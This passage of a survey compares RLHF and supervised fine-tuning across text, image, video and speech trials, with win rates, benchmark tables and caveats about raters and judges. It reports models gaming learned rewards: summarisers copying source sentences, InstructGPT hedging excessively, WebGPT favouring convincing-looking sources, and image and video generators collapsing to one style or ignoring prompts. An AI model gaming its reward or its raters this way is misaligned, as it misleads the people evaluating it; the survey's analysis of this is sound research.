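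The information-theoretic objection applies when two methods start from the same human data, so it fits the standard recipe poorly. There, RLHF adds tens of thousands of comparisons that the SFT model never had, and it can outperform SFT simply because it uses more information from people. Offline DPO on those comparisons would use the same information.

The explanation based on the generation-verification gap applies better to SFT. Like offline DPO, SFT has to learn the generator directly from examples, without first learning a simpler reward. If judging is much easier than generating, learning a reward should help even when people supply only demonstrations. Some imitation methods, known as inverse reinforcement learning, infer a reward from the demonstrations and then train a policy on it. The explanation also implies that the advantage over SFT should be greatest on long tasks that need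 planning, and smaller for short answers or for qualities that are as hard to judge as to produce.

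## Human preference trials on language tasks

The claim that RLHF outperforms SFT grew out of four trials at OpenAI between 2019 and 2022. In each, raters compared a model's outputs with those of an SFT model or with human-written text. The main result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred one side. A win rate of 50% means the two sides did equally well.

### Summaries that copied their source

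Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two of their tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Workers from the labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four continuations. After training on 5,000 choices, the model beat the original on 88% of test passages for cheerfulness and 86% for description, and training on 20,000 choices did no better. These results don't compare the method with supervised fine-tuning, because the original model had not been fine-tuned on demonstrations of either style.

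The other two tasks, both summarisation, included an SFT model. It learned from human-written reference summaries, which were the "TL;DR" lines Reddit users add to their own posts and the highlights published with CNN and Daily Mail articles. The RLHF model learned from 60,000 human labels, without reference summaries. For each pair of models, three workers compared summaries of 1,024 test articles, and the majority preference counted.

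| Opponent of the RLHF model | RLHF's win rate, Reddit posts | RLHF's win rate, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 97% | 80% |
| SFT followed by RLHF | 80% | 74% |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

Human evaluators preferred the RLHF model's outputs to the SFT model's by a wide margin, but they preferred the first three sentences of the source text over RLHF's outputs. Copying those sentences, which requires no training, also beat the SFT model on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, so it did at least as well against SFT as RLHF did.

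The RLHF model had learned to do something similar, copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Its copying was selective, though. It opened 78% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but only 1% when the article began with a label such as "Winner:".

The workers had some reason to prefer copying, since their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. For the RLHF model, 26 Reddit summaries and 29 news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the SFT model, whose errors often came from swapping names or merging sentences wrongly. But accuracy can't easily explain why workers also rejected the reference summaries so often. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some workers were mainly checking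 for copying, which is quick to do, and concluded that the workers had not judged the quality the researchers wanted them to judge.

SFT followed by RLHF, the version closest to current practice, copied far less, at 6% and 30%. Human judges preferred pure RLHF, but SFT followed by RLHF scored highest of the trained models on ROUGE, which measures overlap with the reference summaries. Pure RLHF scored below SFT on ROUGE.

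With samples of 1,024 articles, the margin of error is at most about three percentage points, but results varied by more than that between training runs. On Reddit posts, for example, a model trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 labels 60% of the time.

### Closer supervision of the raters

In the next trial, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to fix the labelers' incentives. They gave labelers paid training, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously during training, as the earlier project had, which made quality easier to check. They also used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and started RLHF from an SFT model. The final dataset held about 65,000 comparisons.

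Labelers compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with the original posters' own. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries 61% of the time, and those of an SFT model ten times larger 43% of the time. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, those two figures imply that the small RLHF model would win about 67% of direct comparisons with the large SFT model. Labelers preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the posters' about 70% of the time.

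The RLHF models had an advantage partly because they wrote longer summaries within the 48-token limit, and longer summaries leave out less. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted labelers' choices from which models wrote the two summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. When they set the lengths equal, the larger RLHF model's win rate fell to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that model's lead over the SFT model of the same size.

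Labelers rated the RLHF models higher on coherence, accuracy and coverage, and coverage improved most. In one post, a 20-year-old asked for tips before a first date. The SFT summary mentioned the beach, how recently the pair had met, and the question of what to bring. The RLHF summary added that they would be cycling there and that the writer was nervous and excited.

On a seven-point scale of overall quality, the larger RLHF model's summaries got the top score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model's summaries and 23% for those written by the Reddit posters themselves. The SFT model therefore nearly matched the quality of the examples it was trained on. It scored low largely because those examples were often mediocre, and the trial doesn't show how well SFT would have done with better ones.

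The researchers also tested the Reddit models on news articles, with no further training.

| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Quality, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit posts, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| Pretrained model with examples in its prompt, 6.7B | 142 | 4.60 |
| RLHF on Reddit posts, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news articles, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
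| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

A model trained with RLHF on Reddit posts wrote news summaries almost as good as those of a model fine-tuned on news, though they were little more than half as long. A model trained with SFT on Reddit posts did no better than the pretrained model. The news result is better evidence for RLHF than the Reddit result, because it suggests that the model had learned something general about summarising. About two-thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships, so news was a very different subject.

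The first three sentences again scored highest, partly because of their length. At the length of the reference summaries, their predicted score falls to 5.68, which is still slightly higher than the reference summaries' score. The researchers also read 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred the opening sentences, and found the labelers' reasons sound. In 13 cases the reference summary omitted a key point, often because its writer expected readers to have seen the headline. In 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. Human-written text can therefore be easy to beat when people wrote it for another purpose.

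### Picking the best of 64 answers

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to answer questions using a text-only web browser. People used the same browser to research questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the model was trained to imitate their commands. People also chose between pairs of the model's answers, each shown with the passages it had quoted as references. The project collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons from 56 contractors, five of whom supplied about half the data.

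The researchers used the resulting reward model for PPO with a KL penalty and for best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling needs no further training. The SFT model generates several answers, and the system returns the one with the highest reward.

Among 175-billion-parameter models, people preferred the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time. They preferred the SFT model's best-of-64 answers to its single-attempt answers 68% of the time. Adding PPO to best-of-n sampling brought little further benefit. Human feedback therefore improved the answers most when it was used to select among an SFT model's outputs, as one would expect if judging an answer is easier than producing one.

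Nakano and colleagues offer several explanations. Making 64 attempts uses more computation and lets the system visit many more websites, then judge afterwards which visits were useful. The reward model had also learned mainly from outputs of the SFT model and of best-of-n sampling, so PPO may have more easily found answers that the reward model scored too highly. PPO also needs careful tuning. Its practical advantage is that the extra computation is needed only once, during training, whereas best-of-64 sampling has to generate 64 answers to every question.

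The researchers also tuned the SFT baseline, adjusting the number of passes through the demonstrations and the randomness of the model's sampling. This removed much of PPO's original lead.

Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback was essential, although they acknowledge that imitation alone might also beat the demonstrators by making fewer random mistakes. New contractors, who received much shorter instructions, preferred the best-of-64 answers, with citations removed, to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

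### InstructGPT against SFT and against GPT-3

The first three trials each covered a narrow set of tasks, but InstructGPT had to handle whatever prompts OpenAI's customers wrote. About 57% of the prompts were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and tested them on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training.

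In the trial's comparison of RLHF with SFT, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time (±2 points, 95% confidence interval). Two better-known results compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. Labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points), and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. Neither result isolates the effect of RLHF, because GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned on instructions at all.

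Under the Bradley-Terry formula, InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.7, and its 73.4% win rate over the SFT model to about 1.0. By this rough estimate, RLHF accounted for about three-fifths of the improvement over GPT-3 and SFT for the rest. When GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt, InstructGPT still beat it 71% of the time (±4 points), about the same as its win rate over the SFT model.

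The choice of examples for SFT mattered about as much as RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using roughly a million examples from each. The SFT model trained on 13,000 prompts with purpose-written demonstrations beat the FLAN model 70% of the time and the T0 model 73% of the time. Public collections favour tasks with answers that a program can check, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted text written for them.

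The trial compared two separately tuned training recipes, so InstructGPT was not just the SFT baseline with RLHF added. The baseline was trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations. RLHF started from a different model, trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in, because that setting worked better for PPO.

### Losses on benchmarks, and other side effects

RLHF weakened some of the model's abilities that SFT had largely preserved. The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models scored when the prompt included a few worked examples. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

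| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

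Plain RLHF scored 8 to 14 points below SFT on the first four tests. Adding pretraining text recovered most of that loss and had little effect on how much labelers liked the model. The RLHF model with the added text beat SFT on three of the five tests, but the SFT baseline was not given that text.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty weight to 100 times its usual value on the smallest model, the performance losses on SQuADv2 and DROP remained, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies to answers to customers' prompts, while the tests contain other kinds of text.

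The effect on safety depended on the instruction. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of sentence completions from 0 to 1. When told to write respectful text, SFT scored 0.199 and InstructGPT 0.196, both less toxic than GPT-3 at 0.233. When told to write biased and offensive text, SFT scored 0.256 and InstructGPT 0.400. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones, which fits the training guidance to put helpfulness first. Human raters judged the SFT model the least toxic of the three, but they also liked its completions least.

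InstructGPT tended to hedge too much, a problem that resembles the copied summaries. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that no one could accurately predict the outcome, and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came from their instructions to labelers to reward modesty about uncertain claims. Labelers may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

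### Open training records from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI didn't release the InstructGPT models from each stage, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison. Some developers now publish a checkpoint after every stage. To help close the gap with closed models, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the data, code and recipe for *Tulu 3* (2024), including experiments that failed. *Tulu 3* reports that some earlier open models did well on chat evaluations but lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions. A good result when people or models judge conversation is therefore weak evidence of ability in mathematics.

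Ai2's Olmo 3 models, from late 2025, go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a team member writes that they chose DPO because it is inexpensive, stable and easy to repeat with changes. Humans play a small role in this preference stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on about 200,000 pairs built by Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's. The conversational version used about 260,000 pairs, some of them judged by GPT models.

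The last stage trains on about 105,000 prompts, with no preference data and no KL penalty. Ai2 later extended this stage for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, running 224 GPUs for another 21 days. VentureBeat reports gains of more than 5 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and more than 4 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. These gains show that reinforcement learning can improve mathematical performance after SFT and DPO, but they are not evidence that learning from human judgements improves it. OpenAI's four trials didn't include a mathematics test.

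The stages do not always come in the same order. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies checkpoints from several open families, including Apertus 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning before DPO and then went through a separate alignment stage. A score from the Apertus DPO checkpoint therefore measures what preferences add to a model that has already had reinforcement learning. Some versions of Olmo 3 skip SFT and DPO and go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so researchers can test whether the earlier stages are necessary. Ai2's newest language models, presented in *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), are pretrained models with no later stages to compare.

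The older trials remain the more direct evidence of what human preferences specifically add. They show clear gains on summaries and open-ended requests, mixed effects on safety, and losses in reading comprehension and translation that took an extra kind of training to repair.

### Unequal data, labour and compute

In all four trials, the RLHF model had human data that the SFT model lacked. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required labelers to spend a similar amount of time writing high-quality summaries for SFT, but they judged this too expensive. Their comparisons took thousands of hours of paid, supervised work, while the SFT model learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free.

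Nakano and colleagues report that a WebGPT demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, since raters had to check each claim against its references. By a rough estimate, the 16,000 comparisons used to train the reward model therefore took about 2,700 hours. The same labour could have produced some 10,700 extra demonstrations, making the set of demonstrations 2.7 times as large.

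Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the SFT model's reward by about 0.13. If that trend had continued, the larger set would have added about 0.19, which corresponds to a 55% win rate over the original SFT model. PPO's win rate was 58%, so more than half of its advantage, measured in reward, could have come from extra labour alone. Extra labour less easily explains the 68% win rate of best-of-64 sampling. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate beyond the data and rely on a reward model's scores.

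RLHF also used more compute. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for the SFT model. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.) Reinforcement learning for Stiennon and colleagues' larger model took about 320 GPU-days. But compute is a less convincing explanation for RLHF's advantage than labour. In the summarising trial, an SFT model with ten times as many parameters still lost to the RLHF model, and InstructGPT's 60 petaflop/s-days were small beside the 3,640 OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

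### Judges who resemble the trainers

Most of the people who judged the final models had also made the choices used to train them, or were colleagues working from similar instructions. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". A high win rate shows that the model has learned what these raters choose, which it can do by exploiting their shortcuts.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned the preferences of the 40 labelers who supplied its training data. They hired a second group who had supplied none of that data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. InstructGPT is therefore unlikely to have learned only the original labelers' preferences, but the new labelers came from the same suppliers and did the same paid task. They also had to guess what the customers who wrote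 the prompts wanted.

New raters help only if they can notice problems that the original raters missed. Most people in a hurry, for example, will find a copied sentence easier to approve than a paraphrase. WebGPT's raters judged whether an answer's references supported it and did not have to do their own research. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for picking sources that look convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. A second group of raters reading the same references would have been no more likely to notice what the model had left out.

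## Trials on images, video, speech and vision-language models

RLHF needs only outputs that people can compare, so researchers have extended it from text to images, video and sound. The objective is still a learned reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model. But raters and the reward model have to assess something other than text, and many of the models being trained don't generate tokens.

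A vision-language model reads an image and writes text about it. It still outputs tokens, so PPO and DPO work as they do for text models, but raters comparing answers must check each one against the image. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) describes these comparisons as substantially more complex and expensive to collect than text ones. The reward model must also take the image as input, and if it is initialized from the model it scores, it can miss the same visual details.

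### Denoising as a sequence of actions

Most image and video generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a few dozen steps. In pretraining, the model sees real pictures mixed with noise and learns to predict how to remove the noise. SFT continues training with the same loss on selected pictures.

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers treat each denoising step as an action. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this setup for flow models. The policy takes the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image as input, and its action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward comes only after the last step, when a scorer rates the finished image.

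Flow models are normally deterministic: the starting noise fixes every later step. The policy then has no alternatives to try along the way. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at each step and adjust the direction of the step so that the overall distribution of pictures stays the same. Each step becomes a draw from a bell curve centred on the model's prediction, and the KL penalty for a step has a simple form:

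KL = (distance between the two models' centres)² / (2 × variance of the added noise)

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced, avoids sampling during training. A diffusion model doesn't readily give the probability of a finished picture, and scoring whole denoising paths would be unwieldy. As *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains, the method instead minimises an upper bound on the loss, built from ordinary denoising errors. Training adds noise to a preferred picture and a rejected one and measures how well the model predicts that noise. Leaving out some constants, the loss is

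−log σ(−β × [(change in error on preferred) − (change in error on rejected)])

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve and each change is relative to the reference model. The loss falls when the model gets better at the preferred picture or worse at the rejected one. It also falls if the error rises by 0.1 on the preferred picture and by 0.3 on the rejected one, although the model has become worse at both.

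### Models that answer questions about images

LLaVA, an open vision-language model, learned to converse from about 150,000 dialogues that GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions, without seeing the images. LLaVA often described things that weren't there. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) first built a stronger SFT baseline by adding about 122,000 human-annotated questions and captions. They then paid $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons of the model's answers, which they used to train LLaVA-RLHF. In each comparison, crowdworkers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if they tied.

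The table shows scores for the models with 7 billion parameters. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | General ability (MMBench) | Open-ended answers (LLaVA-Bench) | Avoiding hallucination (MMHal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on LLaVA's data | 38.7 | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| SFT with added human data | 52.1 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| The same, then RLHF | 48.9 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, then RLHF with facts for the reward model | 51.4 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

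GPT-4 graded the last two columns. It scored answers higher after plain RLHF, but hallucination did not fall, because the policy had learned to write longer answers. The reward model had started from an SFT model and sometimes failed to detect errors. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it five human-written captions of each image, or written reasons for the correct answer, and hallucination fell. They also penalised long answers and wrong choices on questions with known answers, so the extra facts may not account for the whole gain.

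Better SFT data improved general ability far more than RLHF did. It raised the MMBench score by 13 points, while RLHF with the extra facts lowered the score by 0.7 points at this size and raised it by 2.6 at 13 billion parameters.

LLaVA-RLHF looks less impressive when people label its answers. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people mark the hallucinations in 146 answers from each of several models. At least one hallucination appeared in 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers, 80.8% of LLaVA's, and 61.0% of those from LLaVA 1.5, a later SFT model with better data. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human verdicts on hallucination 94% of the time, but Yu and colleagues considered it an unreliable judge on the same benchmark because the notes it received about each image were incomplete.

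#### Correcting the wrong words

Yu and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite only the hallucinated parts of an answer, because a comparison of two long answers doesn't show which words were wrong. They collected 1,400 corrected answers, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Each correction provides both a demonstration and a comparison, since the corrected answer is preferable to the original. The team trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that gives corrected tokens five times the weight of unchanged ones.

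| Training of the 13B model | Answers with a hallucination, out of 146 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Muffin) | 109 | 74.7% |
| SFT on a human-labelled question set | 95 | 65.1% |
| The same, then ordinary DPO on the corrections | 84 | 57.5% |
| The same, then weighted DPO (RLHF-V) | 81 | 55.5% |

SFT on ordinary questions and answers about images accounts for half the improvement. The three-answer difference between the two forms of DPO is too small to show that the weighting matters. The project's headline figure, a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, applies to errors about objects, while the reduction for errors of all kinds is 25.7%. GPT-4 rated the final model higher than Muffin on conversation but lower on detailed description and complex reasoning.

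Yu and colleagues also found that 200 corrections reduced hallucination about as much as 2,200 whole-answer rankings from LLaVA-RLHF. The comparison is uneven, because the rankings judged another model's answers, whereas the corrections addressed Muffin's own mistakes. The trial also didn't include an SFT model trained on the corrected answers, so it can't separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of DPO.

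#### More annotators and stronger teachers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *MM-RLHF*. More than 50 annotators spent two months ranking answers to 30,000 prompts about images, video and safety, which produced over 120,000 comparison pairs. A question that called for a long answer took them over eight minutes. If every answer was poor, the annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they added errors to one to create a contrast.

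The main test used LLaVA-OneVision 7B, an SFT model. Preference training cut its rate of unsafe behaviour from 40.2% to 13.9%, but its score for identifying risks fell from 82% to 76%. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with hallucinations stayed at 38.5%, while the average quality score rose from 3.22 to 4.08. General ability changed little. The MMBench score rose from 80.5% to 80.7%, and the score on a test of high-resolution real-world images fell from 48.4% to 47.0%. Reading text in images improved more, from 62.3% to 69.3% on OCRBench. Automatic checks and GPT-4o produced these scores.

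Some of the gain may come from imitating better models. The answers were written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and open models ten times the size of the 7B model being trained, and Zhang and colleagues tried adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers to the DPO loss. The 7B model improved much less when it instead wrote eight answers itself and a reward model ranked them. On hard questions all eight were sometimes wrong, which left the model no correct answer to learn from. In summarising experiments by Swamy and colleagues, a model's own samples worked better, but their SFT model could already write a reasonable summary.

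### Early work on image generators

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built one of the first general reward models for images. Annotators saw four to nine images for the same prompt, rated each on fidelity, harmlessness and how well it matched the prompt, and then ranked them. The dataset contains 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts. Two annotators agreed about 65% of the time, less often than InstructGPT's labelers, and the reward model also matched human choices about 65% of the time.

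The team trained a generator on these scores without using reinforcement learning in the strict sense. Because the reward model is a neural network, the team could use calculus to work out how a small change to the picture would change its score. Their method, ReFL, passes that information back through one denoising step and adjusts the generator to raise the score. The step is chosen from the last ten of 40 because good and bad pictures are hard to tell apart earlier.

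People then ranked pictures for 466 prompts from real users. All the methods below started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used the same reward model.

| Method | Win rate against Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuning with poor images labelled as "weird" | 55.2% |
| Rejection sampling, one round | 49.9% |
| Fine-tuning weighted by reward | 39.5% |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | 21.0% |

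ReFL ranked first, but it beat fine-tuning with labelled images in only 52% of direct comparisons. The labelled-image method uses the ordinary training loss, and only the labels provide negative feedback. The poor results for rejection sampling also suggest a risk in SFT on a model's own best outputs, since each round further narrowed the training data.

Selecting the best of several outputs worked better than any of this training. When Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to pick the best pictures from sets of 9, 25 or 64, people preferred them to randomly chosen ones 77% of the time on average. WebGPT had shown the same pattern with text.

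Diffusion-DPO used data from Pick-a-Pic, a web application in which users request images and choose the better of two. According to *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024), Pick-a-Pic had gathered more than half a million images, and its makers used the choices to train a reward model, PickScore. For Diffusion-DPO, Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL directly on about 851,000 of these comparisons, and human evaluators preferred the result to the original model.

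*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a later variant, D3PO, which takes its noisy images from the model's own denoising instead of adding noise to finished images. Another variant, Diffusion-KTO, learns from judgements of single images rather than pairs, according to *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025).

### A video trial from annotation to result

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (VideoAlign; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares preference training with SFT on the same judgements. The team gave 16,000 prompts to 12 video generators and paired the 108,000 resulting clips into 182,000 comparisons. Three annotators judged each pair on three separate criteria, visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt, and could declare a tie. Another reviewer settled disagreements.

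The annotators also scored each clip from 1 to 5, which allowed a test of the assumption in RLHF that comparisons train a better reward model than scores do. A reward model trained on their comparisons correctly predicted 72.6% of held-out choices, compared with 70.2% for one trained on their scores. Scores can miss differences that comparisons capture, because two clips can both deserve a 4 even when one is visibly better.

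The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, and a model trained with it often gave very different scores to clips that people considered equal. Liu and colleagues used a version with a setting for how often people call a tie. At the value they chose, two clips with equal rewards have a two-thirds chance of a tie, and each has a one-sixth chance of winning. If the rewards differ by 3, the better clip has an 80% chance of winning and a 19% chance of a tie.

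The team also had to stop the prompt from affecting scores that should depend only on the clip. Their reward model, a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, takes its visual and motion scores from positions before the prompt, where it has processed only the video. Excluding ties, it predicted 73.6% of choices between recent clips. VideoScore, a reward model trained on clips from older generators, predicted 50.2%, about the same as chance. Video reward models evidently go out of date as generators improve and their typical mistakes change.

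For the training experiment, the reward model relabelled the pairs in place of the annotators. An in-house generator with a billion parameters was then trained on them using several methods. SFT used only the preferred clips, while Flow-DPO, an adaptation of Diffusion-DPO, used both clips in each pair. The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained generator's clip above the untrained generator's.

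| Training | Visual quality | Motion | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred clips | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% |
| Flow-DPO, penalty weaker at high noise | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% |
| Flow-DPO, constant penalty | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% |

The middle row shows results with the penalty weighted exactly as the mathematics dictates, by (1 − t)², where t is the share of noise in the picture. At 90% noise, the penalty has 1% of its full weight. With this weighting, the generator learned to make attractive, smooth clips that ignored the prompt. With a constant weight, it improved on all three measures and beat SFT on each.

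The two methods used the same pairs, so extra human data can't explain the difference between them. A bigger problem is that the reward model that scored the clips had also labelled the training data. The gap was much smaller on VBench, a separate automatic benchmark, where the untrained generator scored 83.2, SFT 82.3 and Flow-DPO 83.4. The human trial supported Flow-DPO's improvement over the untrained generator but didn't include SFT.

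VideoAlign also lets users set weights for the three qualities after training, and the reward model then adjusts each denoising step accordingly. When all the weight was on matching the prompt, the clips beat unguided ones on that measure 70% of the time. When the weight was split equally between visual quality and motion, the clips won 27% of the time on matching the prompt and 93% of the time on motion.

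### Flow-GRPO and newer generators

Flow-GRPO trains an image model on new images it generates itself instead of a fixed dataset. It compares each image's reward with the average for images from the same prompt, as GRPO does with text. Generating images is slow, so Liu and colleagues used rougher ones during training, made in 10 steps instead of 40. This made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

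Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks, two of which used rules instead of human judgements to score the images. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and the picture shows three, the counting reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. With rewards like this, the model's score rose from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions. Its accuracy at writing requested text rose from 59% to 92%. Training on two to four objects also raised its counting accuracy with five or six, from 13% to 48%.

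The third task used PickScore, and the average score on test prompts rose from 21.7 to 23.3. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO also outperformed SFT by a large margin, but all their main results come from automatic scores.

Preference training is now common in large generators. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, MovieGen, HunyuanVideo, StepVideo, Cosmos and Wan among the models that use RLHF or DPO after pretraining. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) adds that Qwen-Image and JoyAI-Image use Flow-GRPO, though that doesn't by itself show that people supplied the reward. For video, *Video Generation Models* (2026) says DPO is appealing because good reward models are hard to train. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) uses SFT to remove the worst and most frequent failures, and leaves subjective quality to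 later stages such as RLHF.

### Music and speech

To train MusicRL, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) started from MusicLM, a Google model that turns written descriptions into music, and collected 300,000 pairwise preferences from its users. Human raters preferred MusicRL to MusicLM. A version also trained on scores for sound quality and for how well the music matched the description did best, but those two qualities explained only part of what people liked.

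Speech generators can also use flow matching. Liu and colleagues cite a project that applied GRPO to such a generator by making it predict a spread of possible next steps instead of adding noise to a single prediction. That change required retraining the pretrained model.

### Sizes of the gains and who judged them

| Trial | Comparison | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (text) | RLHF against SFT | 73% win rate | People |
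| ImageReward | ReFL against fine-tuning with labelled images | 52% win rate | People |
| RLHF-V | Corrections with DPO, after SFT | Hallucination 65.1% → 55.5% | People |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 7B | RLHF with extra facts, after SFT | LLaVA-Bench 86.3 → 94.1 | GPT-4 |
| MM-RLHF, 7B | DPO with human rankings, after SFT | Unsafe behaviour 40.2% → 13.9% | Automatic tests |
| VideoAlign | SFT → Flow-DPO, each against the untrained generator | Visual win rate 61% → 91% | Its own reward model |
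| Flow-GRPO | Rule-based reward, against the untrained generator | GenEval 63% → 95% | Object detector |

Outside text, the largest gains are those scored by automatic judges, and in VideoAlign and Flow-GRPO the judge also supplied the training signal. Gains over a fine-tuned baseline are modest when humans judge them. This doesn't mean RLHF inherently does less for images than for text, because the baselines differ. For example, the baseline ReFL was compared with already used the reward model's judgements, whereas InstructGPT's SFT baseline was not trained on comparisons.

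Automatic scores also vary in how well they match human judgements. Xu and colleagues ranked six image generators by their own judgements and by standard metrics. FID, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones, had almost no correlation with the human ranking (0.09). CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its text, had a correlation of 0.60. ImageReward reproduced the human ranking exactly, though six models are a small test.

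### Loss of variety and uniformly pretty pictures

Flow-GRPO trained an image model with a rule-based reward for object placement, both with and without a KL penalty. The model reached 95% either way. Without the penalty, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 because the reward measured only the objects. With the penalty, it fell only to 4.01.

When PickScore supplied the reward, dropping the penalty did no such damage. The aesthetic score rose from 5.39 to 6.15, compared with 5.92 with the penalty. But the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. A reward model that scores one picture at a time can't detect this, so a hundred copies of the highest-scoring picture earn a higher average than a hundred varied ones. The same mechanism can produce over-saturated images. If people tend to pick the more colourful of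 two pictures, training will push every picture towards stronger colour, including those that should be muted.

The KL penalty preserved variety in this trial but made training take longer, and the model still exploited the reward on some prompts. Liu and colleagues found that stopping an unpenalised run early was no substitute for the penalty. Other researchers reward variety directly. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) cites several such attempts, including DiverseGRPO, which factors diversity into the GRPO update.

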